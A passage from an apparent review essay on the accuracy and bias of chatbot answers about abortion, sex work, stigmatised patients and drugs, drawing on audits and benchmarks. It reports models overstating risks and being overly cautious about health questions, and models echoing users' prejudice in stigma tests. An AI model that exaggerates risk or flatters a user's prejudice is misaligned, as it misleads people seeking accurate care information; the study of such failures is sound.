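A larger European test covered more of the questions people ask. Between February and April 2026, a team of journalists posed as three invented women with unwanted pregnancies: a 16-year-old, a 28-year-old on probation in a new job and a 36-year-old mother of two. As each woman, they asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok seven questions in German, English and Italian, for a total of 36 conversations. Dotto (2026), in *Chatbots incitan a las mujeres a consultar fuentes de desinformación*, identifies the first three models as ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.8 and Gemini 3, all far more recent than GPT-3.5.

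*Gut gemeint, schlecht informiert* (Chernobylskaya, 2026) found that models' first answers about abortion were sympathetic and mostly correct. The main exception concerned Caritas, the Catholic welfare organisation. German law requires a woman to attend counselling, get a certificate to prove it, and then wait three days before an abortion. Caritas has not issued these certificates since 2002, but in 11 of the 12 German conversations, models listed it alongside services that issue them. A woman who went to Caritas on this advice would have to book a second appointment elsewhere while the legal time limit approached.

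*Irish MEPs write to Health Minister* (Moore, 2026) quotes further results from the same investigation. At least a quarter of queries produced a link to an anti-abortion website, and questions about other women's experiences got the worst answers. Profemina, a counselling service with ties to Heartbeat International, appeared in about 17% of responses.

Chernobylskaya also interviewed a woman who had asked ChatGPT for German studies on whether she would regret an abortion. One of the three sources it gave her was a text from an anti-abortion network, rather than a study, that took figures from real research out of context. ChatGPT used this text to claim that most women feel guilt and shame afterwards. In an American study that Campaign for Accountability cites, over 95% of women surveyed five years after an abortion considered it the right decision.

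Not everyone accepts that these referrals are errors. InfoVaticana's *68 eurodiputados cuestionan que los chatbots remitan a webs provida* (2026) reports that 68 members of the European Parliament questioned the European Commission in October 2026 about chatbots that recommend anti-abortion resources, and that ADF International, a conservative Christian legal group, called this censorship. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, asked four chatbots what a crisis pregnancy center is and objected that three recommended or relied on Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions.

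A chatbot can link to a Catholic counselling service without being inaccurate, and some women would want the link. It misleads when it presents the service as neutral or says the service does something it doesn't, as happened with Caritas. Counting links cannot separate these cases, so the figure of one in four is a better measure of how visible anti-abortion sites are than of how often the chatbots were wrong. But centres that pose as clinics can endanger women. In 2023 a Massachusetts woman sued a pregnancy centre that had advertised diagnostic ultrasound and missed her ectopic pregnancy, which then required emergency surgery, and the centre settled.

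Chatbots also lead people to abortion providers. Women on Web, which supplies abortion pills by post, reports in *Artificial intelligence pathways to abortion care* that it received 431 clicks from ChatGPT in 2024 and 8,623 in 2025. Requests for pills from those visitors rose from 38 to 1,167. More than half the clicks came from ten countries, most of which have very restrictive abortion laws. The Philippines, Peru and Brazil accounted for the most clicks. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people asked, so these figures can't be used to work out how often ChatGPT recommends the service.

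Published audits of abortion answers don't seem to have covered the main languages of those countries. The closest evidence from a low-income country is *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026), which examined a chatbot's answers in Nepali. It found 62.1% of them accurate and 13.8% inaccurate, but only 35.1% of conversations met all its criteria, which also included safety, relevance and length. The questions covered sex, menstruation and contraception, so the results are not specific to abortion.

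### How often the pills cause serious harm

A chatbot asked about the safety of mifepristone has to deal with figures that seem to contradict each other. The drug's American label puts the rates of most serious complications below 0.5%, based on trials with about 31,000 women. In April 2025 the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, published an analysis of insurance claims for 865,727 abortions with mifepristone. It reported that 10.93% of patients had a serious adverse event within 45 days. *Is ChatGPT Anti-Abortion?*, an issue of an abortion-rights newsletter, points out that both writers of the analysis had long worked for the Heritage Foundation, which opposes abortion.

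Their affiliation doesn't make the number wrong, and using claims data is reasonable. Researchers select trial patients and follow them closely, whereas claims data cover ordinary practice, including women who go to an emergency room and never tell the clinic that prescribed the pills.

Critics mainly object to what EPPC counted as serious. Its largest categories included emergency-room visits and bleeding, but heavy bleeding is part of how the pills work. A visit does not always mean a complication, which was also a problem with the 2021 paper that Sage retracted. The total also included ectopic pregnancies, which the pills neither cause nor treat. EPPC did not send the paper to a journal for review, and outsiders could not rerun the analysis because EPPC did not name the database it had used.

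Older studies show how much the complication rate depends on what counts as a complication. Ushma Upadhyay and colleagues also used insurance claims, from California's Medicaid programme, and in 2015 reported complications after 5.2% of abortions with pills. Major complications, such as those that led to a hospital stay or a blood transfusion, occurred after 0.31%. About 6% of all abortion patients in the study went to an emergency room within six weeks, but fewer than 1% of patients were diagnosed there with an abortion-related complication. A 2009 study of Finnish health registers found adverse events after 20% of abortions with pills, nearly twice EPPC's figure. Most were bleeding, and the registers did not record how severe it was.

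These results are compatible if about a tenth or more of women seek some kind of care after taking the pills, while a few in a thousand are seriously harmed. EPPC's figure would be alarming only if most of the events it counted were dangerous, and its report does not show that they were.

In September 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, told state officials that the Food and Drug Administration was reviewing the safety of mifepristone. *AI Chatbots Are Sending Women to Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (Jessica, 2025) reports that the attorneys general of Missouri, Kansas and Idaho were already suing the agency to restrict access to the drug. The agency was still weighing restrictions in autumn 2026, according to Autonomy News, a reproductive-rights publication. A model with web search will find many headlines about this review, but a review is not evidence that the drug is dangerous.

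A well-calibrated answer would state with high confidence that in early pregnancy the two drugs work for roughly 95 women in 100 or more, that most of the others need more medicine or a minor procedure, and that serious complications affect well under one in 100. It should explain that one widely quoted report gives a figure above 10% because it counts many more kinds of event. It should express less certainty when the pills come from an unknown source or the length of the pregnancy is uncertain. It should also describe the signs that call for urgent care, such as soaking two large pads an hour for two hours in a row.

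### Which law, and from when

In *Can an LLM tell me if I can legally get an abortion?*, Encarnación and Metaxa asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash six questions about legal abortion in each of three states, repeating each question three times. Alabama bans nearly all abortions, Pennsylvania allows them until 24 weeks with many restrictions, and New Jersey sets no gestational limit. Of the 108 full answers, 34% contained false or misleading statements and 45% left out something relevant.

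The most incorrect answers were about New Jersey, although its law is the simplest. ChatGPT incorrectly listed a 24-hour wait as a state requirement. Many other states do have waiting periods, and people write much more about restrictions than about their absence, so the model may have applied other states' rules to New Jersey. Waight and colleagues found that models similarly gave parents in other countries the American vaccine schedule.

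Only 19% of the answers were consistent across the three attempts, but the standard was strict. A set of answers counted as inconsistent if the cited sources changed, even when the content stayed the same. Both models are also out of date.

Newer models still confuse states on other subjects. *Right Number, Wrong State?* (2026) asked two models about state rules on health coverage for pregnant women, infants and parents. Another state's figure appeared in 12.7% of Claude's responses and 19.9% of GPT's. Some of these matches could be coincidences, since many states have similar figures. On the questions about parents, most of the repeated errors were figures from earlier years.

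Abortion law is especially prone to this second problem. In 2024 Arizona's highest court revived an 1864 ban, legislators repealed it, and voters then put a right to abortion in the state constitution. Jessica (2026) notes in *Our Anti-Abortion, AI Dystopia* that many of the state's other restrictions are still in court. According to Autonomy News, Nevada still had a 1911 ban on the books in November 2026, even after the state had codified abortion rights. A model that retrieved only the old statute or only the new right would give an incomplete answer.

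Text about a law also remains in circulation after the law changes. The Supreme Court set out the "undue burden" test in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* in 1992 to decide which abortion restrictions were constitutional, and American lawyers wrote about it for 30 years before *Dobbs* abolished it in 2022. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) uses the test as an example. An answer that applies the old test fails because it describes a real rule that is no longer the law. Refusing to answer because the subject is controversial also fails, because a clear answer exists. The correct reply is that the test no longer applies to federal challenges and that state rules may differ.

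A good legal answer therefore gives the state and the date it applies to, and tells the user where to check it. *Skip the AI*, by If/When/How, an American group that runs a free legal helpline, warns that wrong information from AI tools can delay care or increase someone's legal risk.

### Laws against giving information

Some laws restrict information about abortion as well as abortion itself. The Comstock Act of 1873 still forbids Americans to mail information about how to obtain one, and Congress extended it to computer networks in 1996. The government does not enforce that part, and doing so would almost certainly violate the constitutional right to free speech. In 1975 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Virginia newspaper editor who had printed an advertisement for legal abortions in New York.

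Since *Dobbs*, legislators have again tried to restrict information about abortion. A 2022 bill in South Carolina would have made it a crime to give people information online or by telephone knowing they would use it to get an abortion. A 2023 bill in Texas would have required internet providers to block sites that help people get abortion pills. Neither bill passed. Idaho enacted a law in 2023 against helping minors get abortions without their parents' knowledge, but a federal appeals court blocked its ban on "recruiting" them because that could cover ordinary advice.

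Other countries have gone further by blocking abortion websites. Women on Web's *We're Launching A-Line to Keep Abortion Online* describes a report on the worldwide blocking of the group's sites. The group prepared the report with the Open Observatory of Network Interference, which measures internet censorship. Spain blocked the group's main site in 2020, and its Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that blocking the entire site was unjustified.

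Until July 2022, Germany's criminal code banned doctors from advertising abortions, and courts treated factual information on a clinic's website as advertising. In 2017 a court fined one doctor, Kristina Hänel, €6,000 for publishing such information. A 2019 reform let doctors state that they performed abortions, but not describe the methods they used. Anti-abortion groups faced no such ban, so for years they could describe the procedure online in more detail than the German doctors who performed it.

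## What models say about sex work and other stigmatised groups

Researchers who studied chatbots' answers about abortion could check them against clinical guidelines and statutes, but few have checked answers about sex work this way. There seems to be no equivalent of HRIPBench with questions about how soon after a condom breaks someone has to start HIV-preventing medicine (within 72 hours), whether two sex workers can legally share a flat, or what counts as trafficking.

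Most of the evidence concerns attitudes rather than factual accuracy. Researchers test whether a model would advise an employer to turn someone away, or whether it describes people in demeaning words. These tests don't show how accurate the model is about law and medicine, or whether a respectful reply contains a dangerous mistake.

### Advice about stigmatised people

The best-known test is SocialStigmaQA, which Manish Nagireddy and colleagues at IBM published in 2023. It combines 93 stigmas with 37 everyday decisions. In one, a family doctor asks whether to refuse a new patient who, for example, has sex for money, injects drugs or has had an abortion. Answering "yes" counts as biased.

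Each combination has a plain version, one in which the user expresses doubt, and one in which the user leans towards treating the person fairly, for a total of 93 × 37 × 3 = 10,323 questions. Another 37 questions mention no stigma and serve as controls, since a model whose answers would have the doctor refuse everyone is not biased against sex workers in particular. In the first tests, two open models gave biased answers 45% to 59% of the time, depending on the wording and settings.

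Those models are long out of date, and the list of stigmas is specific to the United States. Gueorguieva and Caliskan (2025), in *Identifying Features Associated with Bias Against 93 Stigmatized Groups in Language Models*, repeated the test on three small open models from IBM, Meta and Mistral. Between 24.6% and 33.5% of their answers were biased. The rate was 11% for characteristics such as old age and 60% for stigmas that people tend to see as dangerous, easy to hide and self-inflicted. Selling sex and using illegal drugs fit that description, but so does belonging to a gang, and an employer who hesitates to hire a gang member isn't necessarily prejudiced.

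The results also depend heavily on which answers a model may give. *SDARE-Bench* (Fong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran SocialStigmaQA on eight open models and found an average bias rate of 2.37%. A small Mistral model scored 1.8% there, while one of the same size scored 32.9% in Gueorguieva and Caliskan's test. The most likely explanation is that Fong and colleagues let models answer "can't tell", whereas Gueorguieva and Caliskan asked for a yes or no. A model can avoid nearly all signs of bias by declining to choose, so a low score on a test that allows this reveals little about what the model would advise if it had to choose.

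Fong and colleagues wrote a test with open-ended replies, using 1,138 messages to a chatbot. Of these, 777 contain subtle stigma and the rest are harmless controls. A classifier trained on experts' judgments found stigma in 31% of the replies. Almost none of these were replies to the controls, so about 45% of the replies to stigmatising messages contained stigma.

Models mostly went along with the user's attitude. They expressed stigma in 69.0% of replies to users who held the prejudice, but in only 12.8% of replies to users who were its target. A model may therefore be much more sympathetic to a sex worker when she asks how to deal with a hostile landlord than when the landlord asks about her. The test offers little direct evidence of this, because only six of its 2,526 items concern people who have sex for money, compared with 36 that concern current drug dependency.

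The remaining items are group chats. Models expressed stigma in 69% of their replies to these, and in 97.5% when all four speakers shared the prejudice. In one such chat, friends decide not to invite someone whose partner has a drinking problem, then tell the assistant to endorse the decision. A model that does so may be following the instruction more than expressing prejudice. The researchers also asked for a single concise paragraph, which leaves little room for objections.

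### When safety software blocks the group

Gueorguieva and Caliskan also tested whether safety software could reduce bias by blocking SocialStigmaQA's questions before a model answered them. Llama Guard 3 flagged 7.6% of the 10,360 questions but put only 44 in its hate category. It classified questions that mentioned "having sex for money" as being about sex crimes. Blocking the flagged questions reduced the share of biased answers from Meta's model only from 33.5% to 32.1%.

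IBM's equivalent, Granite Guardian, did better, cutting biased answers from 24.6% to 14.2%. But the reduction came from its general harm category, while its social bias category caught fewer than 1% of the questions. Both programs may have reacted to words for certain people or activities rather than to the unfair treatment in the question, much as a word-list filter does with training data. If so, they could also block a sex worker who asks how to find a doctor.

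### Who the model imagines as a sex worker

In older research, models completed sentences that left out a person's job. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) tested GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, this way. In one completion of "The woman worked as", the woman was a prostitute, and in one about a Black man, he was a pimp. GPT-2 gave women, Black people and gay people less respectable jobs than it gave men, white people and straight people, and "prostitute" came up often.

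The study measured bias against women and counted sex work among the demeaning jobs. A model could score well on such a test by never mentioning sex workers, which would not make it fairer to them.

In 2024 UNESCO reported a similar pattern in open models. Their stories often gave men jobs such as engineer and women jobs such as domestic servant or prostitute. For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues later analysed more than 650,000 stories by 23 models in ten languages. They found over 1,500 statistically significant stereotypes, and every model produced some harmful ones. This is good evidence that newer models still produce stereotypes, but not that they still link women with prostitution.

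### The same patient in different words

A medical experiment gives the clearest evidence that stigma in a text can change a model's decisions. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave invented notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sickle cell disease is an inherited blood disorder that causes severe pain, and doctors often suspect people who have it of exaggerating to get opioids. Fibromyalgia is a chronic pain disorder that no laboratory test can confirm.

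The researchers wrote a neutral note for each condition, then replaced up to 21 phrases with stigmatising ones. Some cast doubt on the patient by saying he "claims" to have symptoms. Others blamed him, for example by calling him "noncompliant" when he had trouble getting to the pharmacy. A third group maligned him with terms such as "narcotic dependent". Test results and vital signs stayed the same. Each note had 15 versions, and each version had 128 copies with different details, such as the patient's name, age and race, so every model answered 1,920 questions per condition.

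For each copy, the model chose one of four treatments. The choices for sickle cell pain ranged from a non-opioid painkiller to a high dose of a strong opioid. The least intensive choice scored 0, the two middle ones 50 and the most intensive 100. On this scale, an average drop of 10 points could mean that one patient in five got a treatment scoring 50 points lower.

All nine models recommended less intensive care after reading stigmatising notes. A single stigmatising phrase produced a statistically significant change, and more phrases had a larger effect. Expressions of doubt reduced recommended treatment the most, and fibromyalgia was the condition most affected. Qwen and DeepSeek changed their recommendations the most, and GLM the least. The wording had a far larger effect than the patient's race, age or gender. The paper shows the sizes of these effects in charts, while its text mainly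 ranks them.

Statistical significance is easy to reach here because the 128 copies are nearly identical and the results are based on only four basic notes. Some replacements also changed more than the tone. In the neutral sickle cell note the patient "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed", but in the stigmatising one he "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early". A doctor might reasonably treat those two patients differently. More care also isn't always better, and the top score for knee pain went to both ordering a scan and referring the patient to a surgeon, which could be excessive. Still, a patient's treatment shouldn't depend on whether the doctor wrote "claims" or "says".

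Huang and colleagues also gave the models a questionnaire for clinicians, with questions about how much they respect the patient and whether he is likely to exaggerate. Scores fell for every model and every condition. The researchers infer that the models' representation of the patient had degraded, but they measured only the answers. A model could give the same answers by detecting the writer's hostility and imitating it.

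Most of the tests ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. When the researchers increased it for the most affected model in each condition, the effect on treatment shrank but did not disappear. Telling the model to first rewrite the note in neutral language helped less. The experiment did not cover illegal drugs, abortion or sex work, but a model that reads someone's medical records before answering a question about drugs could be influenced in the same way.

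### Kinder words and altered claims

Models also use stigmatising language. In 2025 researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, put 60 clinical questions about alcohol, drugs and liver disease to 14 models. About 35% of the replies contained stigmatising terms, and instructions to avoid them cut this to about 6%. Such terms can affect how clinicians judge a patient. In a 2010 experiment by John Kelly and Cassandra Westerhoff, clinicians who read about a "substance abuser" were more inclined to favour punishment than those who read about a person "with a substance use disorder".

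Rewriting hostile text takes more than avoiding a few words. In *Words Matter*, Bouzoubaa, Aghakhani and Rezapour (2024) looked for stigma about drug use in four Reddit forums that are not about drugs, two of them for medical staff. They found it in 3,207 posts. The stigma was aimed at other people in 1,949 of these posts and at the writers themselves in 1,199.

The researchers then had GPT-4 and Llama 3 rewrite posts of the first kind. They gave each model three prompts: a bare instruction, one that explained what makes language stigmatising, and one that added details of the post's tone and style to that explanation. Five reviewers compared the six versions of 110 posts. They chose GPT-4's version from the bare instruction as the least stigmatising for 40 posts, more than any other version, but as the most faithful to the original for only two. They judged GPT-4's version from the fullest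 instructions the most faithful for 49 posts and the least stigmatising for 18.

One post called decriminalising drugs a "dangerous and dumb idea" and complained about "junkies". Given the bare instruction, GPT-4 rewrote this to say that decriminalisation is a complex topic that deserves thoughtful discussion. The rewrite removed both the insult and the writer's opinion. It also added a factual claim, absent from the post, that states with more lenient policies see more public drug use.

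The most detailed instructions could also lead GPT-4 to change the content. One writer had claimed that people who start using drugs "usually end up dead", and GPT-4 softened this to outcomes that are "often heartbreaking". The original was an exaggeration, but the new version doesn't mention death. A chatbot that softened an overdose warning in the same way would be less useful.

### Sex-work law as a contested answer

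A tester would struggle to write an answer key for a question asking a chatbot which kind of law on sex work protects people best, because the main camps disagree about the goal as well as the evidence.

Full criminalisation makes it a crime to sell or buy sex, as in nearly all of the United States. Its supporters include many police officials and religious conservatives, who argue that it discourages the trade and helps police find victims of exploitation. They can cite a 2013 study by Seo-Young Cho, Axel Dreher and Eric Neumayer, which compared up to 150 countries and found larger reported inflows of trafficked people where prostitution was legal. But countries that look harder for trafficking also report more of it.

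Critics of criminalisation point to its effects on health and safety. Lucy Platt and colleagues pooled earlier studies in 2018 and found that sex workers who had experienced repressive policing had about three times the odds of suffering violence as those who had not. The policing may not have caused the violence, because people who work in the most dangerous places may also meet the police most often. A study in East Java, Indonesia, is better evidence of cause because one district suddenly criminalised sex work while its neighbours did not. Lisa Cameron, Jennifer Seager and Manisha Shah found that this raised sexually transmitted infections among sex workers there by 58%.

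Sweden's approach, which France adopted in 2016 and Ireland in 2017, punishes buying sex but not selling it. The Coalition Against Trafficking in Women supports it, and the European Parliament endorsed it in 2014. A Swedish government inquiry reported in 2010 that street prostitution had halved since the ban. But a street count misses people who have moved online, and the government had told the inquiry to assume that the ban would stay. Northern Ireland banned buying sex in 2015, and a government-commissioned review four years later found no sign that demand had fallen.

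Decriminalisation removes criminal penalties for consensual sex work between adults and relies on ordinary employment and safety law to regulate it. Amnesty International, the World Health Organization and many groups led by sex workers support it. An official review in New Zealand in 2008 found that the number of sex workers had not grown and that over 60% of those surveyed felt more able to refuse clients. But the country still bars people on temporary visas from sex work, and migrants who fear deportation may not report abuse, so a chatbot that cites New Zealand as proof that decriminalisation protects everyone overlooks these migrants.

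The Swedish and New Zealand findings can both be true, because the Swedish ones concern the size of the street trade and the New Zealand ones concern sex workers' control over their work. Someone who believes that buying sex is always exploitation will want a smaller market, while someone who sees sex work as a job will want a safer one. A law could shrink the market and make things worse for the people who remain in it. A chatbot can report all these findings as facts, but it is advocating if it names the best law without saying which goal it has assumed.

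A model's definitions can also favour one side. Under the United Nations trafficking protocol of 2000, trafficking an adult involves means such as force, deception or abuse of the person's vulnerability, though these are not required if the victim is a child. A reply that calls all sex work "trafficking" therefore counts consenting adults as victims, and might cite the discredited figure for trafficked American children as evidence.

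Sex work and trafficking overlap, but nobody has a reliable measure of how much. Traffickers advertise victims on the same websites that independent sex workers use, and some cases are hard to classify, such as that of a migrant who agreed to sell sex but owes the person who arranged the journey more than they can repay. An accurate reply would explain the overlap and the uncertainty about its size, and would neither equate sex work with trafficking nor treat the two as unrelated.

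Testers could check for this kind of slant without deciding which law is best. They could ask the same factual questions about "sex workers" and about "prostituted women", then compare which countries, studies and figures the model mentions. A change in tone alone would mean the model was only adapting to the user's vocabulary. But if the Indonesian study appeared in one answer and the Swedish inquiry in the other, the user's choice of words would have decided which evidence they saw.

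## Whether models do worse on restricted subjects than on ordinary ones

Nearly all the tests described so far covered only restricted subjects, so they can't show whether models do better on ordinary ones. Comparing scores from separate tests doesn't settle this either. In HRIPBench, most models got nearly 90% of the questions about safety limits right. The best model in *RxSafeBench* (2025), which simulates consultations about prescribed medicines, was right in only 59.27% of the cases on contraindications and 38.12% of those on interactions. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that models know illegal drugs better than legal ones.

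### What a fair comparison needs

A more likely explanation is that RxSafeBench is harder. In *DrugRAG* (2025), OpenAI's o3 scored 89% on pharmacy questions, so scores on legal medicines alone can differ by 50 points. Some testers also pick hard questions on purpose. In a study of five chatbots described in BMJ Future Health (2026), researchers wrote questions about cancer, vaccines and other legal subjects to "strain" the models towards misinformation.

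Comparing subjects within one test helps only if each subject has enough questions. *WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026) scored 22 models on 47 questions across ten topics in women's health. Contraception had the lowest average score. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model overall, scored 54.8% on contraception and 80.5% on hormonal health. But contraception had only five questions, each written to expose a particular weakness, so the low scores may reflect hard questions rather than stigma around a politically contested subject.

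Both subjects also need an answer key that experts accept. Two people who marked painkiller questions for Kousar and colleagues agreed on 222 of 230, because the packet states the limits. Street drugs have no packet, and experts disagree even about some legal medicines. In *Lived Experience Not Found* (Chandra, Sriraman and colleagues, 2024), three annotators with backgrounds in psychiatry labelled Reddit posts by whether they described a bad reaction to a psychiatric medicine, and of what type. At first, all three agreed on only 48% of the posts.

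Testers need to count refusals separately from wrong answers. Marking refusals as errors understates a cautious model's knowledge, while dropping them overstates the knowledge of a model that answers only the easy questions. *CLINIC* (2025) counts refusals separately for ordinary medicine, by measuring how often models refuse valid questions that contain alarming phrases such as "kill cancer cells".

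A test also needs questions where the right answer is that something is safe. According to *MedGuardBench* (2026), a model that raised all 17 warnings for every patient would score 100% on one measure but be clinically useless. The benchmark therefore includes safe cases, some matched to the unsafe ones by age and number of medicines.

Finally, testers have to ask each question several times, because answers vary between runs. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, three times through ChatGPT and three times through the programming interface that most researchers use. They listed the medical concepts that each answer added, such as diagnoses and tests, and measured overlap by dividing the number of concepts two answers shared by the number that appeared in either. With GPT-5.3, two answers to the same question overlapped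 by about 65% on average when they came through the same route, and by 61.5% when they came through different routes. The web pages that GPT-5.4 cited overlapped by 17% to 18% between runs through the same route.

Pu and colleagues did not mark the answers right or wrong, so this variation is not an error rate. But a tester who asks about MDMA once and ibuprofen once could easily find a difference that disappears on the next attempt. Repeating a question won't reveal a mistake that a model makes every time, though. Kousar and colleagues asked each painkiller question five times, and GPT-5.6-terra gave its most common answer in 93.6% of runs but got only 54.8% of the questions right.

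### Abortion compared with other health claims

*How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?* (Garg and Fetzer, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison. Garg and Fetzer gave seven models 9,088 health claims that journalists had checked, asked three times whether each was true, and took the majority answer. Error rates ranged from about 0.28 for the best models to 0.44 for the weakest. About 63% of the true-or-false claims in the original collection were true, so a program that always answered "true" would have had an error rate of about 0.37, lower than the weakest model's.

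Garg and Fetzer used keywords to pick out five topics: abortion, COVID-19, politics, news and general health. The models did best on COVID-19 and worst on general health. If restriction or stigma reliably made models less accurate, they should have done worse on abortion than on general health.

The paper gives the error rate for abortion only in a chart, but its supplement includes a regression of how a claim's topic affects the odds of a correct answer, adjusted for the model, the source of the claim and how hard the text is to read. Abortion is the only one of the five topics missing from the regression table, so it must be the baseline. The coefficient for general health is −0.068, which means the odds of a correct answer were about 7% lower for general health than for abortion. The 95% confidence interval runs from 30% lower to 24% higher, so the two topics did not clearly differ. COVID-19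 was the only topic that differed significantly from abortion, with odds of a correct answer 58% higher.

If models got 65% of abortion claims right, they would get between 57% and 70% of similar claims about general health right. This is evidence against models doing much worse on abortion, but the data are still consistent with them doing up to five percentage points worse. The result does not apply to illegal drugs or sex work.

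There are several reasons to be cautious about the regression result. The keyword search groups a claim about a senator's vote on abortion with a claim about abortion pills. Garg and Fetzer also discarded replies such as "Unknown", so declining more often on abortion would not have lowered a model's score. The regression is also inconsistent with the rest of the paper. The text reports that models did worst on claims from *Nature*, but in the table those claims have much better odds than claims from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The paper also describes an adjustment for each individual claim, which would make it impossible to estimate the effect of topic, because a claim's topic never changes. The table probably comes from a simpler analysis than the one described.

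Garg and Fetzer suggest that models did well on COVID-19 partly because developers worked hard to correct myths about it. If they are right, models can answer questions about a bitterly contested subject better than questions about an uncontroversial one when developers pay attention to the contested subject.

### Errors in ordinary medicine

Models make serious mistakes in ordinary medicine too. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built 100 cases from questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, in ten fields such as cardiology and dermatology. For each case, three doctors separately rated a long list of possible actions by how much they would help or harm the patient. The researchers tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that use retrieval. Potentially severe errors appeared in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the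 system, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37% of cases.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order an essential test, though the marking software often counted an action as missing if the model had only implied it. Still, omission was also the main fault in the weakest answers about wheel filters for injecting, so omissions alone are not evidence that prohibition distorted an answer.

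Wu and colleagues tested questions from doctors. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study of patients' questions by Draelos and colleagues, in which four models gave unsafe answers to between 5% and 13% of 222 questions. In WHBench, where answers failed any criterion they did not clearly meet, the share of answers that contained something unsafe or left out something safety required ranged from 12.8% to 90.8%, depending on the model. The error rate for ordinary medicine can therefore fall almost anywhere from 3% to 91%, depending on the system, the questions and the marking. The 34% of answers about abortion law that Encarnación and Metaxa found false or misleading is well within that range.

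The written record on legal medicines also has gaps. *LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) checked whether Wikipedia or a sample of research abstracts mentioned the conditions that each of 574 medicines treats and the conditions that make it dangerous. The texts mentioned 29.0% of the uses and 15.9% of the dangers. The study compared uses with dangers for the same medicine, so the longer articles on famous drugs cannot explain the difference. Among five versions of the open model Qwen2.5, the largest did 18.3 percentage points better than the smallest on uses but only 5 points better on dangers, where it still scored close to chance.

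For illegal drugs the imbalance is probably reversed, because funders have paid for research on harm. A model might therefore give more accurate answers about who should avoid MDMA than about who should avoid an obscure antibiotic, but less accurate answers about how long MDMA takes to work than about how long the antibiotic does. An overall score for each drug would hide both differences.

### Alcohol, nicotine and prescribed medicines

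Alcohol is legal for adults in most countries, and a huge amount has been written about it. In *Assessing Generative AI Chatbots for Alcohol Misuse Support* (*NEJM AI*, 2026), Uscher-Pines, Sousa and colleagues tested seven chatbots with a fictional person who drank too much. They sent 25 messages based on real Reddit posts over seven simulated days, and four clinicians rated the transcripts. Empathy averaged 4.6 out of 5, but quality of information averaged 2.7, the lowest of the five ratings. Every chatbot gave at least one piece of advice that the clinicians considered inappropriate, overstated or inaccurate, though none used stigmatising language.

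Chatbots can therefore give poor information about a legal drug. Clinicians in Giorgi and colleagues' study rated answers about alcohol much like those about opioids and marijuana, but there were so few questions on each that the study could have missed a small or moderate difference.

The evidence on nicotine is much weaker. It comes from a small test that one person posted on an online forum. The tester asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok ten questions each about smoking, vaping and similar products. All four correctly answered that vaping is safer than smoking, but the tester found at least one inaccuracy in 28 of the 40 replies and misleading framing in 35. These faults mostly overstated the risks of the alternatives to cigarettes. One reply repeated the myth that vaping causes "popcorn lung", a rare lung disease.

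The tester asked each question once and was the only person to mark the replies. The tester was not a tobacco researcher and sympathised with harm reduction. Some of the faults the tester found are debatable. One was Gemini's statement that there is little long-term evidence on whether switching to heated tobacco prevents disease. The tester considered this misleading because burning causes most of the harm from smoking, but the statement is reasonable. A marker with a stricter view of nicotine would have found fewer errors of this kind, and perhaps some that understated the risks.

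Chandra and colleagues found a similar tendency with psychiatric medicines. They asked nine models whether each of 239 Reddit posts described a bad reaction to a medicine. Among the posts that did not, Claude 3 Opus reported a reaction in 42% and Claude 3 Haiku in 97%. Haiku's overall accuracy was 56.5%, barely better than the 55.6% it would have scored by reporting a reaction in every post. All nine models are old, and the researchers had made the task harder by selecting posts that mentioned both a medicine and an unpleasant symptom.

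### Illegality, disapproval or medical caution

Several of these studies suggest that models tend to exaggerate risk, but the pattern does not follow the law.

| Subject | Legal status | Direction of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal drugs (HRIPBench) | Illegal | Probably more often overstated risk |
| Self-managed abortion (McMahon and McMahon) | Varies by place | Overstated risk |
| Vaping and other alternatives to cigarettes (forum test) | Legal in many countries | Overstated risk |
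| Psychiatric medicines (Chandra and colleagues) | Legal on prescription | Overstated risk |
| Paracetamol and ibuprofen (Kousar and colleagues) | Sold without prescription | Differs between models |

Illegality can't be the whole explanation, since models also overstated the risks of nicotine products and psychiatric medicines. General medical caution is a reasonable alternative, because a model that is too cautious about all medical questions would exaggerate the dangers of ecstasy even if it had learned nothing particular about the drug. *Position: The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) argues that safety training makes models too conservative about health in general, and that this can harm people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder.

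But general caution doesn't explain the painkiller results very well. GPT-4o-mini approved about 55 of the 114 doses that broke the rules on the packet, and failed to approve only nine of the 74 that were allowed. In HRIPBench, the same model gave more wrong "no" answers than wrong "yes" answers about illegal drugs. It seems to have erred toward "yes" on a familiar pharmacy product and toward "no" on drugs that people disapprove of. Other models erred toward "no" on painkillers as well. GPT-5.6-terra approved about 17 of the forbidden doses but failed to approve 36 of the permitted ones.

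Stigma could explain most of the results in the table. Many people disapprove of drug use, abortion and nicotine, and psychiatric patients face stigma too, while few people object to ibuprofen. However, the answer keys could produce the same pattern. Kousar and colleagues used packet limits, which are stricter than the general medical maximum for paracetamol, so a model that applied the general maximum would appear too permissive. Standard medical advice would appear too cautious in HRIPBench, which used harm-reduction sources that accept some risk. GPT-4o-mini might have followed the same mainstream advice in both tests.

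### An experiment that could settle it

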